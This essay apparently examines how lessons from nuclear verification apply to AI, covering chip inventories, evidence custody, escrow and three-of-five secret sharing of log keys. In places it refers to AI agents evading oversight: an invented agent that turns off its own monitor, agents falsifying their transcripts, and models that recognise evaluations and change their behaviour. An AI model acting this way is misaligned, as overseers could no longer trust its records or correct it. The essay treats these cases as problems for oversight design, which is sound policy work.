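If a detector should register 300 neutrons from a genuine warhead and the agreed total is 1,000, the host preloads it with 700. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, apart from random variation, so the inspector sees a uniform result that contains no image of the warhead. A fake lets through a different pattern of neutrons, so some detectors' totals are too high or too low.

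The host could try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors for the real template and another to disguise a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which set goes with which object. A cheating host therefore has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and only a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection over five independent rounds.

Researchers tested the method in 2016 on arrangements of small steel and aluminium cubes, and it correctly distinguished matching from non-matching patterns. It still needs a genuine warhead as a template, and both governments would have to agree on which one to use. No treaty has yet used this method, or any other information barrier, to verify that a country was dismantling real warheads.

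## Which lessons from nuclear verification hold for AI?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes the IAEA as the most often cited model for governing AI internationally. Nuclear plants and AI data centres both have civilian uses that governments want to keep, and their owners have unrelated secrets to protect.

An inspector can weigh plutonium but not what a model is able to do. The analogy between nuclear and AI verification can therefore fail for practices that depend on weighing something and still hold for others.

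### The case that much carries over

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is an early and detailed case for the analogy. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. The study covers only the case where governments agree on rules for training large models and check compliance through features built into AI chips, such as a tamper-evident log of what each chip did. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame.

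States have given up some secrecy for nuclear verification. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, and states have let inspectors and cameras near centrifuges whose design they wanted to hide. A government that refused to disclose the location of a data centre would be asking for more secrecy than that. Baker roughly estimates that the cost of inspecting large data centres would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear inspections. But governments accepted those burdens after seeing what nuclear weapons do, and Baker concedes that some of the risks from AI are still speculative.

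The most direct borrowing is an inventory of chips. Each advanced AI chip would have a unique number, and its owner would declare where it was. Inspectors would pick numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 500 of them elsewhere. Each pick then has a 5 per cent chance of landing on a missing chip, and for 60 picks

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

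If only 10 chips were missing, an inspector making the same 60 picks would find no gap about 94 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore suits a treaty covering training runs that use thousands of chips, but an evaluator looking for one misbehaving agent among millions of sessions would need a different method.

Baker found no known major failures of the strongest nuclear verification systems, such as IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol. This offers only limited reassurance, because few states are known to have attempted serious cheating under those systems, and any successful cheating would remain unknown. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards agreements.

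Two of Baker's historical findings may be more useful for AI companies than the chip inventory. One is that nuclear inspectors have usually needed tips. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four states, and in three of them it started mainly because intelligence agencies had told it where to look. In the fourth, Iraq, it had exceptional powers after a war. People who inspect an AI company will probably need tips too, and its employees are the most likely source. Limits on talking to staff, like those in Apollo's terms at OpenAI, are therefore a more serious problem than they may appear.

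The other lesson comes from how the system grew. The first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, because states would not yet accept more. When the IAEA strengthened its system in the 1990s, the changes it could adopt by majority vote came years sooner than those each state had to ratify. A guaranteed minimum for AI could also start small, with what developers will accept, but it would need a procedure for adding evidence channels without asking every developer to consent again.

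### Two designs from 2025

In 2025, Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification that governments might use for an AI agreement. They argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so anyone cheating would have to evade all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip records traces of its work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; inspectors may not trust the chip's maker |
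| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total work done, and trusted computers rerun part of what the owner declared | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
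| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie without getting caught |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence through spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Of the six layers, the three that rely on people need little new technology. The three that rely on devices could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers still have to design suitable taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, build small computing clusters that rival states can guard together, and find ways to detect code written to fool a partial rerun. Until then, verifiers would effectively have only the three layers that rely on people, and these are not fully independent, because a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

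In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder. They assumed that developers could spread the training of a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computing needed. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover it.

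On these assumptions, they judge that governments could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on what data centres compute. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even then.

Their main design separates the developer's data centre from the place where checks are run. Hardware at the developer's site makes cryptographic commitments, or fingerprints, of the code, data and models in use. Later, the developer brings the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. If the fingerprints match, computers there run the agreed tests and release only the results. This works like the information barriers designed for warheads, and both sides would again have to trust the equipment.

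Some leading chips already have security features that could make the fingerprints. New networking hardware could make them instead, and Harack and colleagues think it might take as little as several months of focused work to design and deploy. New features inside the chips would take several years to spread. Researchers would still have to find out whether the existing features can withstand very sophisticated attacks, how to inspect and monitor the hardware in a data centre, and how to build a neutral data centre that keeps its data safe from everybody. Harack and colleagues also say their optimism depends on political will.

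The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Miles Brundage co-wrote both. He, Baker, Harack and Trager also took part in the expert roundtable that informed the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*. The brief records wide disagreement about whether verification hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic experts expected it to reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

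### What inspectors cannot weigh

Rost argues that the IAEA can hold states to account because its inspectors measure physical things. They can count centrifuges and measure the proportions of uranium isotopes, and two competent laboratories should get nearly the same answer. There is no comparable unit for measuring a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, and tests cannot prove that the ability is absent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly warns that even developers find it difficult to verify many properties of their own models.

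Nuclear inspectors also have trouble proving that nothing is hidden. Baker notes that for 2021 the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. But inspectors can look for particles that secret enrichment leaves behind, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI.

Unlike uranium, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected evaluations with up to 80 per cent accuracy. Rost adds that evaluators may need to be as capable as a model to judge what it can do, a problem that inspectors of centrifuges do not face. On this view, giving evaluators more access would not solve the problem, because they might not understand what they saw.

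This objection is serious for claims about what a model can do or intends to do, but much weaker for claims about what a company did. An evaluator doesn't have to be cleverer than Agent 17, the invented agent from the first section, to read in a log that it turned off its monitor at 02:14. But she does have to know that the log is genuine, and some agents in the Hugging Face attack experimented with falsifying their transcripts. Unlike a uranium sample, an agent may be able to alter the inspector's records, so AI logs need to be kept where the agents cannot reach them.

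Rost also objects that the IAEA depends on the consent of the states it inspects. Rost compared the IAEA with five AI governance arrangements and rated the IAEA's accountability strong but its power to correct violations strained. These ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that the sample cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. But North Korea and Iran are good evidence for the point about consent, which doesn't depend on the ratings.

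### Chips in place of uranium

One response to the measurement problem is to measure computing power, or *compute*, which frontier models need in huge amounts for training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board regards compute as one of the most promising things to verify. Large data centres are hard to hide, chips are physical objects that governments can count and restrict, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Chips would then play roughly the role that uranium plays in nuclear verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

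*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. It also describes several ways in which compute differs from nuclear material.

**The threshold moves.** Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be roughly enough for a bomb in ten years. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but better algorithms keep reducing the number needed for a given capability. Suppose the number halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with

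10²⁵ / 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations

The new model would be just as capable but fall well below the threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold, but that would burden more harmless projects.

A developer can also work around a fixed limit on training compute. It can train a large model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays below the limit. It can also adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the original, or divide the work between several cloud providers. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have looked like 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each.

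**Models are easy to copy.** Nuclear accounting can detect stolen plutonium because the closing stock is smaller than it should be, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing when stock is counted. Frontier models can take up terabytes, which may make a large transfer easier to notice, but that is a much weaker safeguard. Nuclear accounting therefore works better for chips than for models, though chips are still easier to smuggle than nuclear material because they give off no radiation for border detectors to pick up.

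**AI changes faster than nuclear technology.** States took decades to build the nuclear inspection system. Ansari reports an estimate that verification features inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, more countries might be manufacturing chips, which would make it harder to require the features everywhere. Ansari estimates that the opportunity to require them will likely end between about 2032 and 2036.

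The IAEA's timeliness goals also have no ready counterpart in AI, because nobody can say how long a model would take to become dangerous when its developer retrains it every day. An AI agreement could instead tie checks to events, such as the start of a large training run or a decision to give agents new permissions.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that more physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast links within the group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups.

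This is a good answer to the engineering problem, but it makes consent harder to get because the owner has to let outsiders in. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, and they acknowledge that the vast majority of the approaches they describe still need years of research.

More encouragingly, Ansari argues that the hardware only needs to show evidence of tampering, as IAEA seals do, and does not have to make tampering impossible. Even a powerful state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one without leaving traces. A hidden flaw built into every chip at the factory would be a greater danger.

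Evidence about compute is still only part of what verifiers need. Software can already distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, although nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even a full account of the training would not show whether the resulting model was safe. Baker and colleagues similarly concede that governments could verify that developers followed a technical rule without knowing whether the rule reduced the risk.

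### Inspecting a company instead of a state

Most of this research imagines two rival governments, whereas a guaranteed minimum of access would apply to companies, which are easier to compel. No authority can reliably make North Korea open a building, but a frontier developer operates under a government that can pass a law, impose fines and send officials to inspect. Reliance on states' consent weakens the IAEA, but a government can choose whether to rely on a company's consent, and governments have often chosen to. According to Rost, Britain's AI Security Institute tested frontier models in early 2026 only when developers agreed, and could not compel access or block a release.

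The Soviet Union let American inspectors live at Votkinsk partly because its own inspectors could live in Utah. METR and Apollo have no secret models of their own to open to inspection in return, so AI developers need another reason to give them access, such as a law or a customer's demand.

Companies, like states, worry that inspections will put them at a disadvantage. During the NPT negotiations, countries without nuclear weapons had this fear about their nuclear industries. The nuclear-armed states eased it by accepting inspections of their own commercial plants. A rule that bound every frontier developer could ease the same fear among companies.

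Finance offers other models for checking a company. Ansari compares cloud providers with banks, which have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering. A cloud provider could likewise identify anyone who rents a large amount of compute. Countries could coordinate their rules through peer review, without a formal treaty. The provider's records would be useful to an evaluator because the developer does not control them. But a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to keep such records.

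#### Financial audit

A listed company usually must let an outside accounting firm check its annual accounts. The auditors see confidential records but publish only an opinion and some of the reasons for it, so investors learn whether the accounts are reliable without seeing every contract. If the company withholds important records, the auditors can refuse to give a clean opinion, which alarms investors. Frontier AI developers could accept a similar arrangement without publishing their secrets.

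A company pays its auditor, as Anthropic pays Accenture. Auditors also depend on evidence from outside the company. Wirecard, a German payments firm, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. A good audit confirms the cash directly with the bank that supposedly holds it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to compare a developer's monitoring records with logs that another party keeps.

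Auditors can also compare a company's books with detailed accounting standards, but AI evaluators have no settled standard for how well a developer should monitor its agents.

#### Bank supervision

Bank supervisors work for the public, and the law gives them the right to examine a bank's records and question its staff. In the United States, dedicated teams monitor the largest banks all year. Supervisors can also order a bank to fix a problem, which none of the evaluators at OpenAI or Anthropic can do. Of the oversight models considered here, bank supervision comes closest to access that a developer cannot withdraw.

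Supervisors' access to Silicon Valley Bank did not prevent its failure in March 2023. They had already found serious weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve later concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. Depositors could not have known what the supervisors had found, because supervisors keep most of their findings confidential. If AI supervisors worked the same way, the public would have to trust them instead of the developer.

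For a national law, bank supervision is a better model than nuclear verification for gaining access, and audit is a better model for telling the public what inspectors found. Nuclear verification is more useful for keeping evidence intact between visits and looking for what the inspected party left out.

### Which lessons to keep

| Lesson from nuclear verification | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
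| Agree on access rights before a dispute starts | Holds | A developer with bad results has the most reason to refuse a new request |
| Look for what the other side did not declare | Holds | Internal models and unmonitored agents leave few signs outside the company |
| Get tips from people who know where to look | Holds | Staff can do for evaluators what intelligence agencies have done for the IAEA |
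| Make tampering visible, even if you cannot prevent it | Holds | Altering many chips or records without leaving a trace is difficult |
| Start small and expand | Holds with changes | An AI agreement cannot wait decades to add new evidence channels |
| Keep an inventory of the scarce physical input | Holds with changes | Inspectors can count chips, but the count does not reveal what a model did |
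| Check random samples | Holds with changes | Samples catch large diversions but easily miss one serious incident |
| Time the checks by how quickly harm could follow | Holds with changes | No physical process sets the pace, so events have to trigger some of the checks |
| Rely on the inspected party's consent | Holds with changes | States can refuse, but a law can oblige a company to give access |
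| Offer inspections in exchange for inspections | Fails for evaluators | They have no comparable systems to open in return |
| Define danger by a fixed quantity | Fails | The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling |
| Detect theft by measuring what is left | Fails for models | Copying the weights leaves the original in place |
| Look for physical traces of forbidden work | Fails | No known equivalent of uranium particles reveals what a model was trained to do |
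| Trust that the object behaves the same under inspection | Fails | A model may recognise a test and change its behaviour |

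## Who should keep the evidence if the developer does not?

A developer that holds the only copy of its logs can lose or delete an important one. Giving somebody else a copy reduces this risk but creates another place where thieves, litigants and governments can get at the logs. Custody is easier to arrange if the parties separate the powers to read, copy, alter, release and destroy the logs, because different bodies can hold them.

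### Five separate powers

In the invented log from the first section, Agent 17 turned off its own monitor. The developer has to read that log to fix the problem, and an evaluator has to read it to check the developer's public statements, but neither needs to alter it.

| Power | What could go wrong if only the developer had it | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Outsiders would depend on the developer's summary | The developer and an approved evaluator can both read the log |
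| Copy | The developer might keep only one copy | An outside custodian holds an encrypted copy that it cannot read |
| Alter | The line for 02:14 could vanish | Nobody may change an entry, but staff can add corrections |
| Release | Bad results might stay secret | The evaluator publishes findings; releasing the log itself takes several bodies or a court |
| Destroy | The developer could delete the log before anyone asked for it | The custodian deletes it after an agreed period, with a second body's consent |

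Institutions outside AI have divided these powers for decades. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential records in secure research data centres. The researchers can't remove the records, and officials release their results only after checking them for anything that might identify a person or a business.

U.S. law treats access to cockpit recordings separately from their publication. After a plane crash in the United States, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listen to the recording. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the board may not release the audio to the public, but it must publish any part of the transcript that it decides is relevant to the accident. It must do so at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when it puts most of the other factual reports on the public record. The board therefore can't delay publishing embarrassing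 passages it considers relevant until people lose interest.

This separation recently broke down in a way that matters for AI. The board had been publishing images that show the pitch and loudness of sounds in cockpit recordings over time. In *Docket Status*, a notice on its website, the NTSB said that people had used such images to reconstruct approximate audio, including from the crash of UPS flight 2976 in Louisville. The board took its entire public archive of investigations offline. According to NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026), it had restored most of the files by the end of May, but 41 were still under review.

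The board had kept the recordings secure and released only something it considered harmless. A custodian of AI evidence could make the same mistake by publishing a chart of a developer's computing use or a close paraphrase of a model's reasoning. So the custodian needs to consider what a skilled outsider could work out from a summary, which will change as analysis tools improve.

### Leaving everything with the developer

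The cheapest option is to leave the evidence where it is and require the developer to preserve it. This creates no new copies for anyone to steal. Frontier developers also have strong reasons to guard their systems against foreign intelligence services, and they can afford better security than a small nonprofit.

But outsiders may not discover that a developer has broken its duty until the evidence is gone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a regulator who investigates a harmful AI system without a copy of the model. She can save her own transcripts and the version name the provider reports. If the provider has quietly updated the model since the incident, she cannot test the version that caused the harm.

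Courts can help a little. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) examines a lawsuit over MiDAS, the automated system Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The parties disputed access to claimants' files and a list of about 44,000 people affected. The court ruled that a party could not use its exclusive control of a data system to insist on the most burdensome way of producing the records. The party that controlled the system was also mainly responsible for proposing whose files to search and which search terms to use.

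This would be useful against an AI developer that claimed its logs were too complicated to hand over. But someone has to sue first, and a court cannot order a company to produce a log that it deleted two years earlier.

A preservation duty is also weak if the developer goes bankrupt. Nobody may be left to pay for the servers, and a buyer may want the models without the old logs.

### Evaluators as custodians

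An evaluator that keeps the evidence can start work on it immediately and is likely to notice if something is missing. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for fees or its next invitation may hesitate to use the evidence.

An outside custodian can also destroy evidence. In 2001, staff at Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, shredded large quantities of Enron documents as US regulators began to investigate the energy company. Andersen had a professional duty to investors, but it also earned millions from Enron and had its own reputation to protect. An AI evaluator that had approved a system shortly before an accident could also be tempted to destroy evidence.

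Stored evidence could also be stolen. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to list seven security risks of giving outsiders access to frontier models. Some of these, such as accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after an evaluation ends, also apply to stored evidence. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get. It recommends ordinary security principles that would suit any custodian, such as giving people only the access they need, for only as long as they need it, and collecting as little data as possible.

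An evaluator that followed this advice would keep the evidence behind its published findings and leave the rest with someone else. In its investigation at OpenAI, for example, METR might have kept the passages its report relied on and enough of the surrounding transcripts to show their context. It could then have defended its report without having to guard more than a thousand transcripts.

### A supervisor or a government

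Rosenbacke and colleagues would give custody of the evidence to an independent supervisor who works inside the developer. Each important decision, such as a release, would leave a record of the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. The supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary that identified who made the decision and said whether anyone had challenged it. If the summary left something out, the supervisor would report why and how long the omitted information would stay secret.

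The supervisor would also keep the names of those who objected, so that a junior employee could oppose a release without being publicly known for it. This would protect staff better than Apollo's terms at OpenAI, under which the company can learn who wants to talk.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no developer directly pays the people watching it. They suggest testing a supervisor's independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". Evaluators who work for the developer's own contractor would fail this test.

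At first, the supervisor's powers would come from a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a developer could withdraw from it, restructure or move its work abroad when the stakes were highest. They also accept that the supervisor would still depend on the developer for access and expertise. Three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea. For now, the group asks developers only to publish more about their own decisions, which they could do without a supervisor.

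Such a contract would have to let the supervisor keep existing records after the developer withdrew, and the supervisor would need to store them outside the company. Otherwise, the developer could end the contract and take back the evidence on the same day.

A regulator or government institute would be harder to dismiss. It doesn't need a developer's money to survive, and a law can require developers to send it records. The public may be able to hold it to account through a legislature or the courts. For a national system, these advantages probably make a public body the best candidate to decide who may read the evidence.

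Governments are less suitable as the sole keepers of the evidence. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A single archive holding the logs of every frontier developer would be at least as attractive to foreign spies.

Officials could also use the evidence for other purposes. An intelligence agency might want to learn how a company's agents find software vulnerabilities, or a minister might want to leak damaging files about a company that had criticised the government. US law on accident investigations shows how widely trade secrets can legally be shared. The U.S. Code lets the National Transportation Safety Board share a company's trade secrets with another federal agency that requests them for official use, with a congressional committee, or with a court that keeps them confidential. The board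 can also reveal them to the public to protect health and safety, after warning the company and hearing its objections. Each exception has a sensible purpose, but a developer handing over its logs would want to know which agencies could ask for them.

### What escrow can and cannot do

Companies already pay outsiders to store software in case its maker fails. Suppose a hospital relies on specialist software from a small supplier. If the supplier went bankrupt, the hospital would still have the program but not the source code needed to maintain it. In *software escrow*, the supplier deposits the code with an escrow agent, who keeps it secret unless an event named in the contract occurs, usually bankruptcy.

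An AI developer could deposit encrypted logs with a commercial escrow agent, who would store them without reading them. This would work reasonably well if the developer went bankrupt. The agent would have no interest in AI policy and would probably cost less than a new public institution.

Escrow poses three difficulties. Source code changes with each version, but AI agent logs change every second, so a monthly deposit could miss the incident that outsiders wanted to investigate. A deposit may also be incomplete or impossible to open, and nobody will know until the escrow agent tests it. Finally, a bankrupt supplier rarely has much reason to oppose the release of its deposit, but an AI developer under investigation might dispute whether the event agreed as the trigger for release had occurred. A cautious escrow agent would then wait for a court or arbitrator to decide, especially if the developer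 was paying its fees.

An escrow agent is therefore better suited to storing the evidence than to deciding who gets access. An evaluator or regulator could decide in writing when the evidence should be opened, and the agent could be required to comply.

### A secretariat run by rivals

Governments that distrust each other might not accept either country's regulator as custodian. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. A technical secretariat governed by both countries would receive narrow, authenticated records of how developers used their chips. It would compare these records with chip inventories and could request managed access to a site if something looked wrong.

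Daley wants the country under inspection to be able to check what the secretariat collected, kept and disclosed, which he calls *filterability*. The secretariat would also limit how long it kept the records, because they could reveal more later. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The same reports, combined with satellite pictures, hiring data and power readings, might also reveal when the next model was due.

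Daley's main worry is that a country that fears such inferences will share less data, making its rival less certain that the country is complying. The rival will then demand more access, which will increase the country's fear. Better analysis tools may make this worse because, while they help the secretariat detect cheating, they also help it, or anyone who steals its files, learn secrets.

Daley presents the agreement as a case for thinking through these problems and says it is not a model to implement directly. The agreement rests on the assumption that both governments want early warning of each other's progress more than they want to hide their own. In his view, no one has yet shown that any monitoring system could separate evidence from secrets when the adversary is a state.

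A secretariat would be slow and expensive to set up just to check a company. It would also need a rule for settling disagreements, since two governments with equal votes could each block the release of evidence about their own companies. The test-ban network avoids much of this problem by sending every member the data as it arrives, but developers would not agree to share raw logs so widely.

### What a court can demand

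Every custodian needs to plan for a court order. In Charnock and colleagues' earlier example, the breach at Capital One, the bank had tried to keep its investigators' report confidential.

In 2019 an intruder obtained Capital One's data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020). The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the work at their direction and send its report to them. US law usually lets a party withhold documents it prepares for a lawsuit, and the bank argued that the report qualified.

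Customers sued the bank and asked for the report. In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. The court accepted that lawsuits had been likely when Mandiant started work. But the bank also had to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the prospect of a lawsuit, and it failed to. The old and new agreements described the same services. Capital One had also paid Mandiant partly from money set aside under the old contract, and its lawyers had the report sent to regulators, the bank's auditor and dozens of employees.

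The order was against Capital One, not Mandiant. A court can still order a company to hand over a report written by an outside firm if the company has a copy. Litigants in the United States can also demand documents from organisations that are not part of the case, so an evaluator or escrow agent could receive an order of its own.

This reasoning creates a particular problem for a guaranteed minimum. A developer that has agreed in advance to record its agents' activity and give incident reports to an evaluator will struggle to argue later that it made those records because of a lawsuit. This is only an inference from one district court ruling, and judges elsewhere might decide differently. A court order to hand over evidence also does not necessarily make it public. In this case, the plaintiffs received the report under a protective order, which limits what they can do with it.

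Still, companies respond to such rulings. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, suggested that companies limit who sees an incident report outside the legal department and consider whether they need a written report. That may be good advice for a company that expects to be sued, but it would leave an evaluator with fewer written records. Capital One warned the court that the decision would discourage companies from hiring investigators before an incident. The judge replied that the bank could have used a different firm, a different team or a different scope of work.

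Lawmakers have dealt with this problem for flight recorders. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §1154*, a party to a lawsuit generally cannot demand cockpit material that the NTSB has not published. A judge can make exceptions but must restrict who sees the material. If the material becomes evidence, the court must keep it under seal, as the law's text on govinfo also states. Nobody may use the NTSB's accident report in a lawsuit for damages.

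A contract between a developer and an evaluator could not create this protection, because the people who might sue have not signed it. A legislature could, but it would have to decide how far to limit access to evidence for people harmed by an AI system. The flight recorder rule is a fairly good compromise, since it allows a judge to see the recording when a fair trial requires it. Until such a law exists, the parties to a custody agreement can at least settle who will tell the developer about a court order and how quickly, so that the developer has time to object. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on a procedure for compelled disclosure before an embedded assessment begins.

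### Any three of five keys

Several bodies can share custody of the evidence so that none of them has to be fully trusted. In *threshold secret sharing*, each body holds a share of the key to an encrypted file. An agreed number of holders can combine their shares to recover the key, but any smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979.

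Suppose the key to Agent 17's log is the number 20, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The system picks two random numbers, here 4 and 3, and uses them to draw a curve that starts at the key:

f(x) = 20 + 4x + 3x²

Each holder gets the height of the curve at one point.

| Point (x) | Holder | Share f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer | 27 |
| 2 | An evaluator | 40 |
| 3 | A government institute | 59 |
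| 4 | A university in another country | 84 |
| 5 | An escrow company | 115 |

Only one curve of this type passes through any three points, so three holders can work out where it starts. For the first three holders, the calculation is

key = 3 × 27 − 3 × 40 + 59 = 20

Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. If only the developer and the evaluator combine their shares, they get as far as

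key = third share − 39

Since the third share could be anything, so could the key. (With small ordinary numbers they could rule out some possibilities. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, which leaves every possible key equally likely.)

No holder can read the log alone, and neither can any two. To block access, three have to refuse, because if only two refuse, the other three can still open the file. More generally,

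holders needed to read + holders needed to block = total holders + 1

If any three of five holders can read the log together, blocking access also takes three. Requiring four to read it would better protect the log from collusion, but any two holders could then block an investigation.

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its election results among three trustees and required all three to take part in decrypting them. One trustee lost his share, so nobody could ever count the votes. Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the association decided to hold the election again and require only two of the three trustees. The results can now survive one lost share, but two trustees could collude to decrypt them.

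A system that needs any three of five shares is considerably more robust than one that needs all three of three. If each holder had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its share, a three-of-three system would fail about 27 per cent of the time. A three-of-five system would fail only if at least three holders lost their shares, which has a probability of about 0.9 per cent.

These figures assume that the holders are independent, and in the example above they might not be. If the developer pays both the evaluator and the escrow company, it may be able to count on three refusals, including its own. If three of the holders are in the same country, its government might compel them to open the log in secret. The holders should therefore have different sources of funding and fall under different governments, and at most one of the other four should depend on the developer.

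#### When the developer has the only copy

Suppose the key is split properly among five holders, but the encrypted log exists only on the developer's servers. After an incident, four holders agree to open the log, but the developer says the disk has failed or refuses to let them in. The four can recover the key but cannot get the log it decrypts. Three holders would have to withhold their shares to block access, whereas the developer can block it alone by deleting the log.

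Iran's camera recordings had the same weakness, since they were stored under joint seals in Iranian buildings. Secret sharing controls who can read the evidence but doesn't stop anyone from destroying it. To protect against destruction, at least two outside bodies need to hold complete encrypted copies, which the developer must send as it makes the records. If it sent them weekly, it would have up to a week to remove the most damaging records first.

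These bodies can be different from the key-holders, and they don't have to be trusted as much, because they can't read what they store. A thief who stole an encrypted copy would still need three shares to read it. Storage should also cost little. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation averaged two million tokens each, at about four bytes per token, they would take up about 10 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary phone. Guarding the keys and paying people to read the logs would cost far more.

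The developer should use a new key for each day or each cluster, so that the key to one night's log does not open the entire archive. The holders should occasionally decrypt a small random sample, because they cannot otherwise tell whether the encrypted files contain real logs or meaningless data.

Once three holders have opened a log, anyone who can see it can also copy it, so the evaluator should read it in a secure room like the Census Bureau's and take away only what she needs for her findings.

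Some evidence will be split among companies even if nobody plans it. An AI agent may run on one company's model, use another company's tools and work for a third, and each keeps its own records. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of AI agents do, would have each company continuously publish fingerprints of its logs and disclose the contents only when a legal process requires it. The fingerprints are cheap to store for years, even if the logs are not, but they can only confirm that a surviving log is genuine. Someone must therefore still preserve the logs. The six months that EU law sets as a minimum for some AI logs can be too short, because intruders may go unnoticed for longer and lawsuits take years.

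### How the arrangements compare

Most of these arrangements have no track record with AI evidence, so the ratings here are judgements based on how similar institutions behave. "Capture" means the custodian gradually comes to serve the developer it is supposed to check.

| Custodian | Independence | Security against theft | Risk of capture | Exposure to court orders | Risk of state misuse | Cost | If the developer fails |
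|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a duty to preserve | None | Good, with no extra copies | Total from the start | High | Low to moderate | Low | Evidence may disappear |
| Evaluator | Depends on who pays | Often weaker than the developer's | High if it needs new invitations | High | Low to moderate | Moderate | Survives while the evaluator has funding |
| Government institute or regulator | Strong | Mixed; a single archive is a major target | Moderate | High, unless a law limits it | High | Moderate, paid by the public | Survives |
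| Commercial escrow agent | Moderate | Good for encrypted files | Moderate if the developer pays | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Survives while someone pays the fees |
| Joint international secretariat | Strong against companies | Uncertain | Low, but governments may deadlock | Low if a treaty gives it immunity | Moderate | High | Survives |
| Split custody (three of five) | Strong if the holders are independent | Strong until someone opens the file | Low | Spread over several holders | Low if they are in different countries | Moderate | Survives if outsiders hold copies |

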